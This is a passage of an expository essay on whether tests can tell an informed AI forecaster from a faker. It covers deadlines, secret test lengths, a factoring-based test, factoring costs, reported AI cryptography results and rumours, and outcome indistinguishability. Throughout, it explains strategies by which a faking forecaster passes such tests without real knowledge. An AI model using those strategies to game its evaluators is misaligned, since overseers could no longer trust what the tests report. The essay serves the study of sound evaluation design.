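In the third row, the computer could finish the simulation in under two minutes, but the slowed test takes more than twice the age of the universe to reject the forecaster. The delay comes from the linear time limit, which allows the test very little computing until the record is extremely long. A tester allowed n³ steps on a record of n outcomes could run 10¹² steps by day 10,000. Changing the limit wouldn't help in the last row, because the tester can't reject before finishing the simulation.

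### Why a deadline undoes the test

If the office has to decide after three years, the test will have finished its simulations for only finitely many programs. A faker that can run the testing program finds these programs' adverse sequences in advance, then forecasts as if the weather were drawn at random from them. It gives program 0's sequence a probability of 1/2, program 1's 1/4, and program m's 1/2ᵐ⁺¹, and assigns the remaining probability to fair coin tosses. If program m's sequence occurs, the faker has given it a probability of at least 1/2ᵐ⁺¹, which is twenty times the threshold for failing. The faker therefore passes on every possible sequence of weather without randomising.

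Neither paper describes this faker, but it follows from the way Hu and Shmaya build their test. It needs little more computing than the test itself, and far less than the general search through every history. It also doesn't contradict their theorem. The faker is itself a program, so it has a number on the list and an adverse sequence of its own. The test would eventually fail the faker on that sequence, but not before the deadline.

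Without a deadline, the faker would have to cover the adverse sequences of all the programs at once, including those whose simulations are still running. Even the first day's forecast could depend on whether some of those simulations will ever finish, so the faker would need to solve the halting problem.

Hu and Shmaya's second theorem generalises this. If a computable test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, a faker that could solve the halting problem would pass it with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence, for any δ above zero. The proof uses versions of the test cut off after one day, two days and so on. For each cut-off, an ordinary program can find a strategy that works, using the finite search from the last section. To pass the whole test, the faker needs an opening that it can extend to every later cut-off. Such an opening exists because there are only finitely many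 openings of each length, and if every one eventually failed, no strategy would work for a late enough cut-off. But a program that checks one cut-off after another can never confirm that an opening will keep working.

No AI system can solve the halting problem, whatever its hardware or algorithm. This makes the protection stronger than any based on a hardness assumption, which a clever algorithm might overturn. But the protection exists only if the record can go on forever.

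### Hiding the length of the test

A tester who needs a deadline might keep it secret. *Efficient testing of forecasts* (Chang and Lyuu, 2010) shows that Sandroni's theorem no longer applies if the forecaster does not know in advance how many days the test will last.

A simple family of tests, not taken from the paper, shows why a faker may need to know a test's length to pass it. There is one test for each length from 1 to 1,000 days. The n-day test fails a forecaster only if the first rain falls on day n and the forecaster gave that sequence a probability below 5%. A forecaster who gives the true probabilities therefore passes each test with probability above 95%. A faker who knows the length always passes by forecasting 0% until the last day and 100% on the last day. To be sure of passing without knowing the length, a faker would have to give a first rain on day n a probability of at least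 5% for all 1,000 values of n. Only one day can have the first rain, so these probabilities add up to at most 100%, and no more than 20 of them can reach 5%. Even if the faker randomises, there is some length at which it passes with probability at most 2% when the first rain comes on the last day.

More computing power doesn't help the faker here, and the tester only has to multiply a few numbers. But the faker fails only if the first rain happens to fall on the tester's secret last day. If the tester draws the test's length at random with odds the faker knows, the faker again faces a mixture of tests it can pass.

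Secrecy works in this example because each length has its own 5% risk of failing an honest expert. An open-ended test has a single 5% risk for its entire duration. Against such a test, a faker who doesn't know the deadline can plan for a date later than any the tester might choose.

Chang and Lyuu also consider forecasters who pick a deterministic program at random at the start, with any odds they like, and use it for every forecast. They show that these forecasters are not powerful enough for Sandroni's theorem either. Fortnow and Vohra's list suggests that this is because, whatever the odds, some finite set of programs has 99% of the probability, and a single sequence can eventually defeat every program in the set. A faker can avoid this by calculating its odds for a test of a particular length.

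### What an unlimited record is worth

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that deadlines cause the same trouble for every test that passes the truth. This includes tests that require the expert to hand over a complete theory at the start, which can be nonmanipulable if the record never ends. For any number of days fixed in advance, a faker with unlimited computing can choose a theory at random so that, with probability close to 1 − ε, the test won't reject it within that time, whatever the weather does. The deadline must be fixed, because the strategies for later and later deadlines can approach a limit that doesn't protect the faker from eventual rejection.

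*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) deals with processes in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. For these processes, an infinite record lets the tester determine an unknown quantity q exactly, which is enough to tell informed from uninformed experts. A finite record, however long, gives only an estimate of q, and even an estimate as accurate as the tester likes isn't enough to tell the experts apart.

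Olszewski and Sandroni show that, for any test that passes the truth, even one with unlimited data, a faker can start with any finite list of guesses about how nature behaves and choose a theory that will very probably pass if any one of the guesses is right. The test can still catch the faker if nature behaves in a way that is not on the list. Foster and Vohra add that, in a test that can reject at any time but never has to declare a pass, the number of days before a faker fails can be extremely large and depends on the faker.

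An open-ended test might still be useful to an office that never has to make a final decision. Hu and Shmaya compare a test to a contract that lets the client charge the forecaster with failure at any point during the service. The office could use the AI system's forecasts every day and keep the right to dismiss it. But the office can base a dismissal only on simulations it has finished. In an hour, the cluster can repeat everything the office's computer will do in the next 114 million years and prepare its forecasts accordingly.

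A tester with a deadline and less computing power than the forecaster therefore needs a test that takes much less computation to run than to fake. Simulation can't provide one, because a forecaster who is faking can repeat the tester's calculations and use the results. The difficulty of factoring large numbers might make such a test possible.

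## A test built on factoring, and how large the numbers must be

An ordinary computer can multiply two 309-digit primes in less than a thousandth of a second, but every published method for recovering the primes from the product would take the same machine at least billions of years. Fortnow and Vohra used this difference to build a forecast test in which the tester only has to multiply and check, while a forecaster who wants to fake the test has to factor.

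### The rule

The tester reads the record as a string of bits, with rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. The first part of the record encodes a number m, and the rest encodes a possible factorization of m. If the factorization is incorrect, the forecaster passes. If it is correct, the tester multiplies together the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each bit after m, and fails the forecaster if the product is below ε.

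This product is the probability the forecaster gave to the factors, given that the record began with m. Forecasts made while m is still appearing don't count. Fortnow and Vohra's encoding lists the primes from largest to smallest, with the number of times each one occurs, so every number has exactly one correct factorization. The examples below use products of two different primes and omit the repeat counts.

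Suppose a test lasts ten days, with four bits for m and three for each factor. If it rains on all of the first four days, m is 1111 in binary, or 15. The correct factorization is 5 × 3, or 101 followed by 011. The remaining six days can go 64 ways, and the tester passes every forecaster on 63 of them. The tester checks the forecasts only if the weather is rain, dry, rain, dry, rain, rain. A forecaster who said 50% every day gave this sequence a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%, and fails if ε is 5%.

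To run the test, the office has to multiply the proposed factors and check that they are prime. Both take polynomial time. Fortnow and Vohra make the test run in linear time by padding the record with meaningless outcomes until its length matches the number of steps in the check. The office wouldn't need this formal device, because a laptop can check a 2,048-bit factorization in about a second with standard methods.

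### Why an informed forecaster passes

Let p(m) be the probability that nature starts the record with m, and let q(m) be the probability that the correct factors follow. An informed forecaster gives the factors exactly the probability q(m), and so can fail only on numbers for which q(m) is below ε. The chance of failing is therefore

Σ p(m)·q(m) over all m with q(m) < ε, which is less than ε · Σ p(m), and so at most ε.

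For example, suppose the record has a 60% chance of starting with 15, and the correct factors then follow with probability 3%. Otherwise it starts with 14, and the factors 7 and 2 follow with probability 90%. If ε is 5%, the informed forecaster can fail only when the record starts with 15, and its chance of failing is 0.6 × 0.03, or 1.8%.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the forecaster knows nature's probabilities after every possible history. Suppose nature picks two large primes at random and shows their product, then the primes. Once the product is shown, the true probability of the correct factors is 100%. An expert who knows exactly how nature picks the primes but can't factor the product doesn't know what to forecast next, and fails the test as a faker would. So honest experts can count on passing only if they know the factors or can work them out.

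### Why a faker has to factor

Suppose a faker passes the test on every possible sequence. Someone who wants to factor a number m can give the faker the bits of m as if they were weather and ask for the next forecast. If the faker forecasts a 70% chance of rain, they draw "rain" with probability 70%, report the result to the faker as that day's weather, and repeat until they have a complete set of factors.

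The chance that this produces the correct factors is the product of the probabilities that the faker gives to each of their bits. The test checks this same product, which must be at least ε, or the faker would fail on the sequence in which m is followed by its factors. With ε at 5%, finding the correct factors takes at most 20 tries on average, and multiplying them confirms that they are correct. If the faker randomises and passes with probability 95%, each try succeeds with probability at least 0.95 × 0.05, so the average is at most about 21.

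For a product of two 1,024-bit primes, the record has 4,096 outcomes, about as many as 11 years of daily weather. Each try needs only 1,024 forecasts, because dividing the product by the first prime gives the second. Twenty tries take 20,480 forecasts, or less than six hours if the faker makes one a second. The result would be the private key of a typical user of RSA, an encryption scheme in which each user publishes the product of two secret primes. Someone guessing the larger prime at random would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries.

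### How a forecaster that can factor fakes the test

A forecaster that can factor waits until m is complete, finds the factors, and gives them a total probability of ε. It can divide the remaining probability in any way, because every other continuation passes. For the example with 15, the table shows a faker that gives the correct factors 5% and divides the other 95% as if the weather were a fair coin.

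| | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain | rain |
| Faker's forecast of rain | 52.5% | 45.2% | 58.7% | 35.2% | 72.9% | 81.4% |
| Probability given to the outcome | 0.525 | 0.548 | 0.587 | 0.648 | 0.729 | 0.814 |

The product is 6.5%, so the faker passes. Its forecasts start close to 50% and become more confident as the weather keeps matching the factors, because a fair coin would probably have differed from them by then. With a 2,048-bit number, the same method gives forecasts above 99% from the eleventh matching outcome onwards. If the weather ever differs from the factors, the faker can no longer fail.

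In a daily test, the faker also gets about five days to factor m. It can forecast 50% for each of the first four days after m, which leaves a product of 6.25%, and then give every remaining bit of the factors a probability of 100%. A spy who records encrypted messages can wait decades for a better computer, but a faker can't, because the office already has its dated forecasts. So the office only needs numbers that the forecaster can't factor during the test.

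### The cost of factoring larger numbers

The best published method for large numbers of this kind is the number field sieve. It looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by m. For 15, these could be 4 and 1, since their squares, 16 and 1, both leave a remainder of 1. So 15 divides 4² − 1² = (4 − 1)(4 + 1), which gives the factors 3 and 5. When m is large, the sieve collects billions of relations between products of small primes, then solves a very large system of linear equations to combine them into two such squares.

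The number of steps grows approximately as

L(m) = exp(1.923 · (ln m)^(1/3) · (ln ln m)^(2/3)).

This grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits, but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

In 2020, a French and American team factored RSA-250, a number with 829 bits, or 250 decimal digits. According to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, the work was equivalent to 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core and was spread over tens of thousands of machines. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* lists a 232-digit number as a previous record, set in December 2009, so the record rose by only 18 digits in the decade up to RSA-250.

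Two larger factorizations followed in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 using about 4,900 days of GPU time, which cost an estimated $414,000. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that AI coding agents helped Lu move existing sieve software to GPUs and tune it. Stephen Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, then used the company's AI model Claude for similar work and factored the 896-bit RSA-896 in ten days, using about 30 years of GPU time. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* describes this as the largest publicly verifiable result and adds that Weis found no significant improvement to the algorithm.

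The formula predicts that RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the reported GPU times differ by a factor of 2.2. These figures agree well, given that the two projects may have used different chips. The table uses the formula to scale up from the 30 GPU-years for RSA-896. It assumes that the work divides perfectly among the chips, which favours the faker.

| Bits in m | Work compared with RSA-896 | Time on a million GPUs | Time on a trillion GPUs |
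|---|---|---|---|
| 896 | 1 | 16 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 1,024 | 30 | 8 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| 2,048 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 million years | 1 year |
| 3,072 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹² years | 4 million years |
| 4,096 | 2.9 × 10²² | 9 × 10¹⁷ years | 9 × 10¹¹ years |

A cluster of a million GPUs, about the size of the one in the earlier examples, could fake a 1,024-bit test overnight, but a 2,048-bit test would take far more computing power than it has. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 2 × 10¹¹ times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number that set the record in 2020.

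Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía* (2026) repeats a common claim that factoring a 617-digit number, the size in the 2,048-bit row, would take longer than the age of the universe. By the estimate here, that is true only for someone with fewer than about 75 GPUs, so an office testing a large AI company shouldn't rely on it.

These extrapolations are rough, because the formula leaves out a correction that disappears only for extremely large numbers. *New RSA number factored*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, uses different equations and estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-260, while the formula gives 9 × 10¹⁰. The office can cover that difference by adding about 130 bits to m. It can also add bits to offset more efficient computing. Lu estimates that his software made sieving, the step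 that takes the most computation, about ten times more efficient than the best earlier public work, and about 140 extra bits would offset that gain.

### Covering a trillion-fold advantage

Suppose the forecaster has a trillion times more computing power than the office planned for. If the only way to fake a test were to try every possible key, each extra bit in the key would double the work. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so 40 more bits would cancel the advantage.

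Factoring needs a larger increase in length, because the sieve is much faster than trying every candidate. To make a 2,048-bit number a trillion times harder to factor, the office must extend it to about 4,100 bits. This adds little to the office's computing. With simple methods, multiplying numbers twice as long takes four times as many steps, and checking that they are prime takes about eight times as many. But the record also doubles in length, from 11 years of daily weather to 22. The office would probably run out of outcomes long before it ran out of computing power.

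### Better algorithms

These margins only work against a forecaster whose factoring method is no faster than the number field sieve. An older method, the quadratic sieve, takes about exp(√(ln m · ln ln m)) steps, which for a 2,048-bit number is about 800 million times more than the number field sieve needs. Changing the algorithm therefore gave the same speedup as about 800 million times more hardware, and the gain is larger for longer numbers.

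Another improvement of this kind could be just as large. Suppose a new algorithm changed the powers in the formula from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/4 and 3/4, with the constant still at 1.923. No such algorithm is known, but it would factor a 2,048-bit number with about a hundredth of the work that RSA-896 took, which a few GPUs could do in a month or two.

A polynomial-time algorithm could be even worse for the tester or useless to the faker, depending on the exponent. An algorithm that took n⁶ steps for an n-bit number would factor a 2,048-bit number on the cluster in less than a hundredth of a second. One that took n¹⁰ steps would need about 4,100 years. To make the n⁶ algorithm take a million years, the office would need both a number of about 825,000 bits and more than 4,500 years of daily weather. The office could calculate this only if it knew the algorithm existed.

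In 1994, Peter Shor published a polynomial-time factoring method for quantum computers, but it needs a large, reliable machine that nobody has built. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) traces how the estimated size of that machine has fallen. Estimates in 2019 put the requirement for factoring a 2,048-bit number at about 20 million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google reduced the estimate to less than a million. The French company Alice & Bob now estimates that 22,593 qubits of its own design could do it in 3.14 days.

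The last estimate depends on hardware far better than any that exists. It assumes that a qubit goes 100 years without one particular kind of error, but the company's researchers have reached 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If that error occurs about once an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the company sells this technology. Still, an office that expects its forecaster to have a quantum computer shouldn't use factoring, because doubling the length of m multiplies the sieve's work by almost a trillion but Shor's by only about eight.

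### What AI has found so far

Until recently, a tester could assume that a new factoring algorithm would come from the small community of people who work on such problems, and that they would publish it. AI systems are now good enough at mathematics to make this assumption less safe.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that unreleased Claude models had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the cryptography relies on problems that are hard to solve, such as finding a grid point very near a given location. One paper gives a new quantum algorithm for some problems on *structured* lattices, whose extra symmetry makes encryption more efficient. The US standards institute NIST has based two widely used encryption standards on structured lattices.

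The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, reviewed the work in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). In the simplest case, the new algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps, where n measures the size of the lattice. This grows faster than any polynomial, but much more slowly than people had expected for these problems.

It is no use against real keys. The standards use n = 256, and the number of operations needed is far above 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, because the formula leaves out very large factors. CIRG says that breaking even the smallest keys would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic nevertheless said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

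Anthropic showed the results to members of CIRG on 16 November and published them two weeks later. In between, the company and its reviewers knew of a faster algorithm that others who relied on these lattices didn't. That was responsible behaviour, and nobody could have used the algorithm to fake anything. But a company with a practical factoring algorithm could keep it private for much longer, and until then its forecaster would pass the office's test.

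CIRG also mentions, in a footnote, slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that use "OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis". This hypothesis, a longtime working assumption among theorists, is roughly that deciding whether a long list of short logical conditions can all be true together requires exponentially many steps. The footnote gives no details of the refutation. Even if it is correct, it doesn't directly weaken the factoring test, because the sieve already takes far fewer than exponentially many steps.

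The evidence of a fast algorithm for factoring itself is mostly rumour. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI and Anthropic had a polynomial-time algorithm. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later crossed out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. Neither company has published such an algorithm, and at the end of that month Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) found no evidence for one.

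Six AI-generated papers from Google Research may have fed the rumours. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware company Ledger, explains in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that the papers prove the running time of the existing sieve without relying on unproven assumptions. This doesn't make the sieve faster or help the tester, who would need a proof that no algorithm can be much faster.

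AI systems may eventually find such proofs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both presented proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement in algebraic complexity theory that certain families of polynomials can't be computed by small formula-like programs. A tester needs this kind of result, one about what efficient algorithms can't do, but VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply that factoring is hard, and no result so far shows that it is.

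Attackers can also avoid the hard problem. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) describes a way to forge signatures for a 1,024-bit RSA key with about 1,380 years of processor time, compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 years for factoring the key. The method requires temporary access to a service that will apply the secret key to any number the attacker sends. It doesn't reveal the factors, so it wouldn't help anyone cheat on Fortnow and Vohra's test, which asks for them. But a test that asked for RSA signatures would be weaker than its designer thought, even though factoring is as hard as before.

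### Hard numbers and typical numbers

Fortnow and Vohra proved that a forecaster who can pass on every sequence can factor every number. If factoring is hard, some sequence must therefore defeat any efficient faker. The theorem doesn't establish how often such sequences occur. Suppose only one number in a million were hard to factor. Factoring would still be hard in the worst case, so no efficient faker could pass on every sequence. But if an office drew its numbers at random, a faker would pass 999,999 times out of a million.

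A tester needs factoring to be hard in the *average case*, for the numbers that actually occur. Fortnow and Vohra suggest that nature could choose two large primes at random and reveal their product, then the primes. They say that a forecaster who passes under this distribution can factor such products on average, which would break many encryption systems. The evidence that factoring is hard is much better for these products than for most other numbers, because a great deal of money has depended on them for decades.

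A long number can still be easy to factor if its primes are badly chosen. For example, 9,991 is 9 less than 100², so it equals 100² − 3², or (100 − 3)(100 + 3), which is 97 × 103. The same trick works on a 2,048-bit number if its two primes are close enough together. Mediasat reports that in October 2026 the makers of most major browsers blocked eight website certificates from an Indian company because their keys were weak. If the primes that nature produces have some weakness, a faker who notices it may not need the sieve.

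Lattices have an advantage over factoring, because a proof links the difficulty of typical instances to that of the hardest. In the *learning with errors* problem, someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations that the list almost satisfies, with a small random error in each. Without the errors, school algebra would reveal the list. Oded Regev proved that an efficient method for typical instances of this problem would give an efficient quantum method for certain problems on *all* lattices, including the hardest. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) used this link to extend a claimed algorithm for learning with errors to every lattice, but the algorithm itself had a flaw. Nobody has proved a similar link between random products of two primes and the hardest numbers to factor.

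Regev's result is about lattices without special structure. Anthropic reported no faster attack on these, and CIRG thinks that its other findings strengthen the case for them. But the smallest public key in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme based on unstructured lattices, has 9,616 bytes, so a forecaster's record would need about 77,000 outcomes, or more than two centuries of daily weather, just to state the problem.

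### Hash functions and physical limits

A *hash function* scrambles an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and there seems to be no better way to find the input than trying one after another. Nature could pick a secret 128-bit input at random and show its 256-bit hash, followed by the input. The tester only has to calculate one hash. The record has 384 outcomes, or just over a year of daily weather, compared with 11 years for factoring. A trillion-fold advantage in computing power requires only 40 more outcomes.

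The input is shorter than the hash so that there is almost certainly only one correct answer. Fortnow and Vohra need this to prove that informed forecasters pass. If 1,000 inputs had the same hash and nature were equally likely to show any of them, an informed forecaster would give each a probability of 0.1% and fail almost every time. More generally, if a problem has up to j correct answers, an informed forecaster's risk of failing can rise to jε.

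Good hash functions have little mathematical structure that an algorithm could exploit. The Block quotes the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake as saying that the lattice results vindicated the decision by Bitcoin and Ethereum to plan on using only hashes. But nobody has proved that any hash function is hard to reverse, and no theorem like Regev's links typical inputs to the hardest ones. Quantum computers would help a faker somewhat, since Lov Grover's method reduces 2¹²⁸ tries to about 2⁶⁴ steps, but a 256-bit input makes up for this.

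Physics may also offer some protection. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a computer erases one bit for each input it tries, searching for a 256-bit input would take about a trillion times as much energy as the sun will give off in its lifetime. For a 128-bit input, the minimum is only what a one-gigawatt power station produces in about 15 years, so physics doesn't rule out that search.

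A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle get below this limit. More importantly, the limit only restricts how many steps a computer can take. It implies that nobody will ever try every 256-bit input, but a solver might not need to try them all, so a tester who relies on physics still has to assume that no shortcut exists.

The office can reduce that risk by combining several problems in one test, just as CIRG recommends that designers combine encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations. The record would show a hash and a product of two primes, followed by the hash's secret input and the primes. A forecaster would fail only if all the answers were correct and it had given them a joint probability below ε.

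The joint probability of the two answers can't be higher than the probability of either one, so a faker has to solve both problems. If an AI system found a fast way to factor, it would still have to reverse the hash. The proof that informed forecasters pass doesn't change, because there is still only one correct set of answers. But the record needs more than 4,400 outcomes, and they have to contain both problems. There is no sign that ordinary weather does.

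## Do the events being forecast contain a hard problem?

Suppose the weather office applies the factoring test to its actual rain record. The test can fail a forecaster only if the outcomes that follow the number m encode m's factors. If the weather behaves like a series of coin tosses and m has 2,048 bits, the chance of that is less than one in 10⁶¹⁶, so in practice every forecaster passes. Using a shorter number doesn't help, because for the outcomes to encode the factors even once in a thousand tests, m can have only about ten bits, and anyone can factor a number below 1,024.

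If factoring is hard, every efficient faker fails the test on some sequence. Fortnow and Vohra think this suggests that Sandroni's theorem has "little relevance" to testing practical forecasting algorithms. But that also depends on the events being forecast, because a test built on a hard problem can catch a faker only if those events sometimes produce the problem's solution.

### When nature has no secrets

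Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), however, showed in *Can theories be tested?* that faking doesn't require enormous computing power when a polynomial-time algorithm generates the events. They call a test complete if it passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. They proved that, for every complete polynomial-time test of such events, some polynomial-time forecaster who knows nothing about the algorithm passes with high probability.

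One can build such a faker from the ideas behind Sandroni's theorem, though Chung and colleagues may prove their result differently. Suppose nature follows one of K laws, each of which computes tomorrow's chance of rain from the past weather. The faker has the list of laws but doesn't know which one nature follows. It gives each law the same weight at first and forecasts the weighted average of their predictions. After each day, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the laws that gave that day's weather a higher probability. For example, if there are two laws, one that always gives an 80% chance of rain and one that always gives 20%, the faker starts at 50%, then forecasts 68% after one wet day and 76% after two.

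These forecasts are exactly right if the events follow one of the K laws, chosen uniformly at random. A test that passes correct forecasts with probability at least 1 − ε therefore fails the faker with probability at most ε in that case. Since each law has a 1/K chance of being chosen, the faker's chance of failing under any one law is at most Kε. If ε is 5%, this bound is 10% for two laws, but for a thousand laws it is useless because it exceeds 100%.

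The faker can do better by rehearsing. It simulates the test under each law, gives more starting weight to the laws on which it failed more often, and repeats. After about ln K/(2δ²) rounds, it picks one of the rounds at random and uses that round's starting weights in the real test. It then fails with probability at most ε + δ, whichever law is true. This works because if the faker kept failing on one law, that law would soon have most of the weight, and the faker would forecast almost exactly as an informed forecaster does. The test has to pass informed forecasters. With δ at 5%, a thousand laws take about 1,400 rounds, and a million laws take twice as many. Computer scientists call this method multiplicative weights, which Chung and colleagues list among their paper's keywords.

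If the faker knows nothing about nature, the list has to contain every program up to some length. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, or roughly a dozen characters. The cluster from the earlier sections, at 10²² operations a second, would take four years to run one operation of each. The method still counts as polynomial-time because the length of nature's law stays fixed as the record grows. In practice, a forecaster would have to find the law some other way, such as by fitting a model to past data.

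A faker that finds the law is no longer ignorant. If it starts with equal weights on K candidate laws, the squared gaps between its forecasts and the true probabilities add up to at most (ln K)/2 on average, however long the record. For a million laws, that limit is 6.9, which means a typical gap of at most 2.6 percentage points over 10,000 days. The office's test can't tell this faker from an expert, but the office would get good forecasts from either.

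Fortnow and Vohra's example of a nature that reveals the product of two random primes, then the primes, seems to contradict the theorem. This nature runs in polynomial time, but if such products are hard to factor on average, no polynomial-time faker can pass the factoring test on it, so the theorem can't cover this case. The theorem may require nature to compute each outcome from the public record alone, without storing primes that the record doesn't yet show. Or it may count a test as complete only if the test passes experts who run in polynomial time. The factoring test fails those experts here because they can't factor the product. On either reading, the difficulty comes from nature storing the primes before it reveals them.

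Most natural processes have secrets in this sense, since a rain record shows almost nothing about the atmosphere that produced it. But a secret creates a hard problem only if the record determines it and nobody can extract it in a reasonable time. The product of two primes determines them, but a rain record is compatible with countless states of the atmosphere, so even unlimited computing wouldn't identify the right one. Without a secret like the primes, a natural process creates a hard problem only if it does more computing than the forecaster can.

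### The cost of passing every small check

A tester usually cares about one source of data, not about every possible sequence. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, studied how large a predictor must be to satisfy every check up to a given size on one source. In their example, a medical board audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives patient files, either with the real outcomes or with outcomes drawn at random from the program's own probabilities. The program is *outcome indistinguishable* if no checker in some chosen class can tell the two apart. For every checker A in the class,

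|Pr[A accepts a real case] − Pr[A accepts a simulated case]| ≤ ε.

Unlike a forecast test, a checker doesn't have to pass forecasts that give the true probabilities. For example, it might look for a difference in survival between two groups of patients. A test that required such a difference would be unfair to an honest expert, because some natures produce one and others don't. The checker is fair because it only compares the program's simulated outcomes with the real ones, so the board will notice if the program invents a difference. Dwork and colleagues point out that Sandroni's faker only has to match the pass rate of whichever nature does worst on the test. To satisfy the checkers, a program has to match the actual source of the outcomes, so it needs data or knowledge about that source.

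But a forecaster may not need much computing power to pass. If the board sees only the files and the stated probabilities, a program with at most a constant times s/ε² logic gates is enough, however complicated nature is, where s is the number of gates in the largest checker. With ε at 5%, s/ε² is 400 times s. To build the program, one starts with any predictor, looks for a checker that separates its simulated outcomes from real ones, and uses that checker to correct the predictor. Each correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities by at least some minimum amount, so a number of corrections proportional to 1/ε² is enough, and each adds about as many gates as one checker has.

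Suppose each case is a product of two large primes and the outcome is the 200th binary digit of the larger prime. If that digit is hard to work out from the product, a program that always forecasts 50% passes every small checker, because none of them can distinguish a right digit from a wrong one. The factoring test avoids this by checking all the digits together, which anyone can do by multiplying.

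The computing power needed rises steeply if the board can also query the program about patients of the board's choosing. Each correction then needs a copy of the previous program for every query the checker makes. With two queries per checker and 400 corrections, the number of copies has 121 digits. That number applies only to this construction, but Dwork and colleagues also show that some such growth is unavoidable if a standard counting problem is as hard as people think.

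The problem is to count the groups of k people in a network who all know one another. To count groups of ten, one can count the groups of nine among each person's acquaintances, add the results and divide by ten. So a checker can verify the program's answers about groups of ten by asking it about groups of nine, one question per person. Other checkers verify its answers about groups of nine by asking about groups of eight, and so on down to groups that are easy to count. A program that passes all the checks must therefore get the hardest counts right for most networks.

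For a network of 1,000 people, each checker takes roughly a billion steps, or a tenth of a second on the office's computer. Counting the groups of ten takes about 5 × 10²³ steps by the best published methods. That would take the same computer 1.6 million years, but the cluster could do it in under a minute. So the office can make demands that it couldn't meet itself, and a forecaster with enough computing power can meet them honestly.

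Dwork and colleagues use the result to argue that auditors should at least be able to query a risk-prediction program, because past predictions alone allow only weaker checks. The result is harder to apply to forecast testing because the real outcomes in the example are answers to questions about these counts, so the data source has to supply correct answers. In the hardest version of the result, the predictor must solve PSPACE-hard problems, and the source may take exponential time to produce its outcomes, which no weather station does.

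### Predictions that are easy to check

In the factoring test, anyone can check a proposed answer by calculation, before or after the answer is revealed. Many real predictions can be checked easily only by waiting to see what happens. The difference matters for honest experts, whom the factoring test can fail on only one continuation of each record. If the office instead failed everyone who gave the actual outcome a probability below 5%, it would fail any honest expert who correctly thought that 100 outcomes were equally likely.

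The office can still use such a rule if it knows that the answer isn't random. Suppose the outcome depends only on facts that are already fixed, such as the chemical sequence of a protein. An informed forecaster gives the right answer a probability of 100%. The minimax argument no longer helps a faker, because a random mixture of fixed answers isn't itself a fixed answer, so the test doesn't have to pass someone who reports it. Foster and Vohra discuss such restrictions and note that the test then depends on prior knowledge about nature. If the office wrongly assumes that the answer isn't random, it will fail honest experts.

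| Prediction | Who could produce it | What it takes | What a correct prediction shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors of a 2,048-bit product | Whoever chose the primes | The secret, or a million years on a million GPUs | The forecaster has the secret or a much faster way to factor |
| Shape of a protein | A laboratory, or a trained AI system | An experiment, or many known structures and modest computing | Skill with similar proteins, or access to the result |
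| Position of an unseen planet | An astronomer with good measurements of its neighbours | Accurate data and a laptop | A correct theory of the orbits, or a telescope |
| Rain in one town on a day two months ahead | Probably nobody, with any confidence | Far better measurements than exist | Very little, unless confident forecasts keep coming true |

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has given competitors the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It had learned from more than 100,000 known shapes, and it can predict a typical new one on a single GPU.

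A tester can't safely rely on protein folding as a hard problem, even though finding the best fold for an arbitrary chain is NP-hard in simplified models. Real proteins usually fold within seconds, so the ones that occur in nature are unlikely to be the hardest cases. They also resemble one another, which lets a system learn from past examples. A tester who relied on this difficulty in 2015 would have lost the protection within five years, without anyone finding a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

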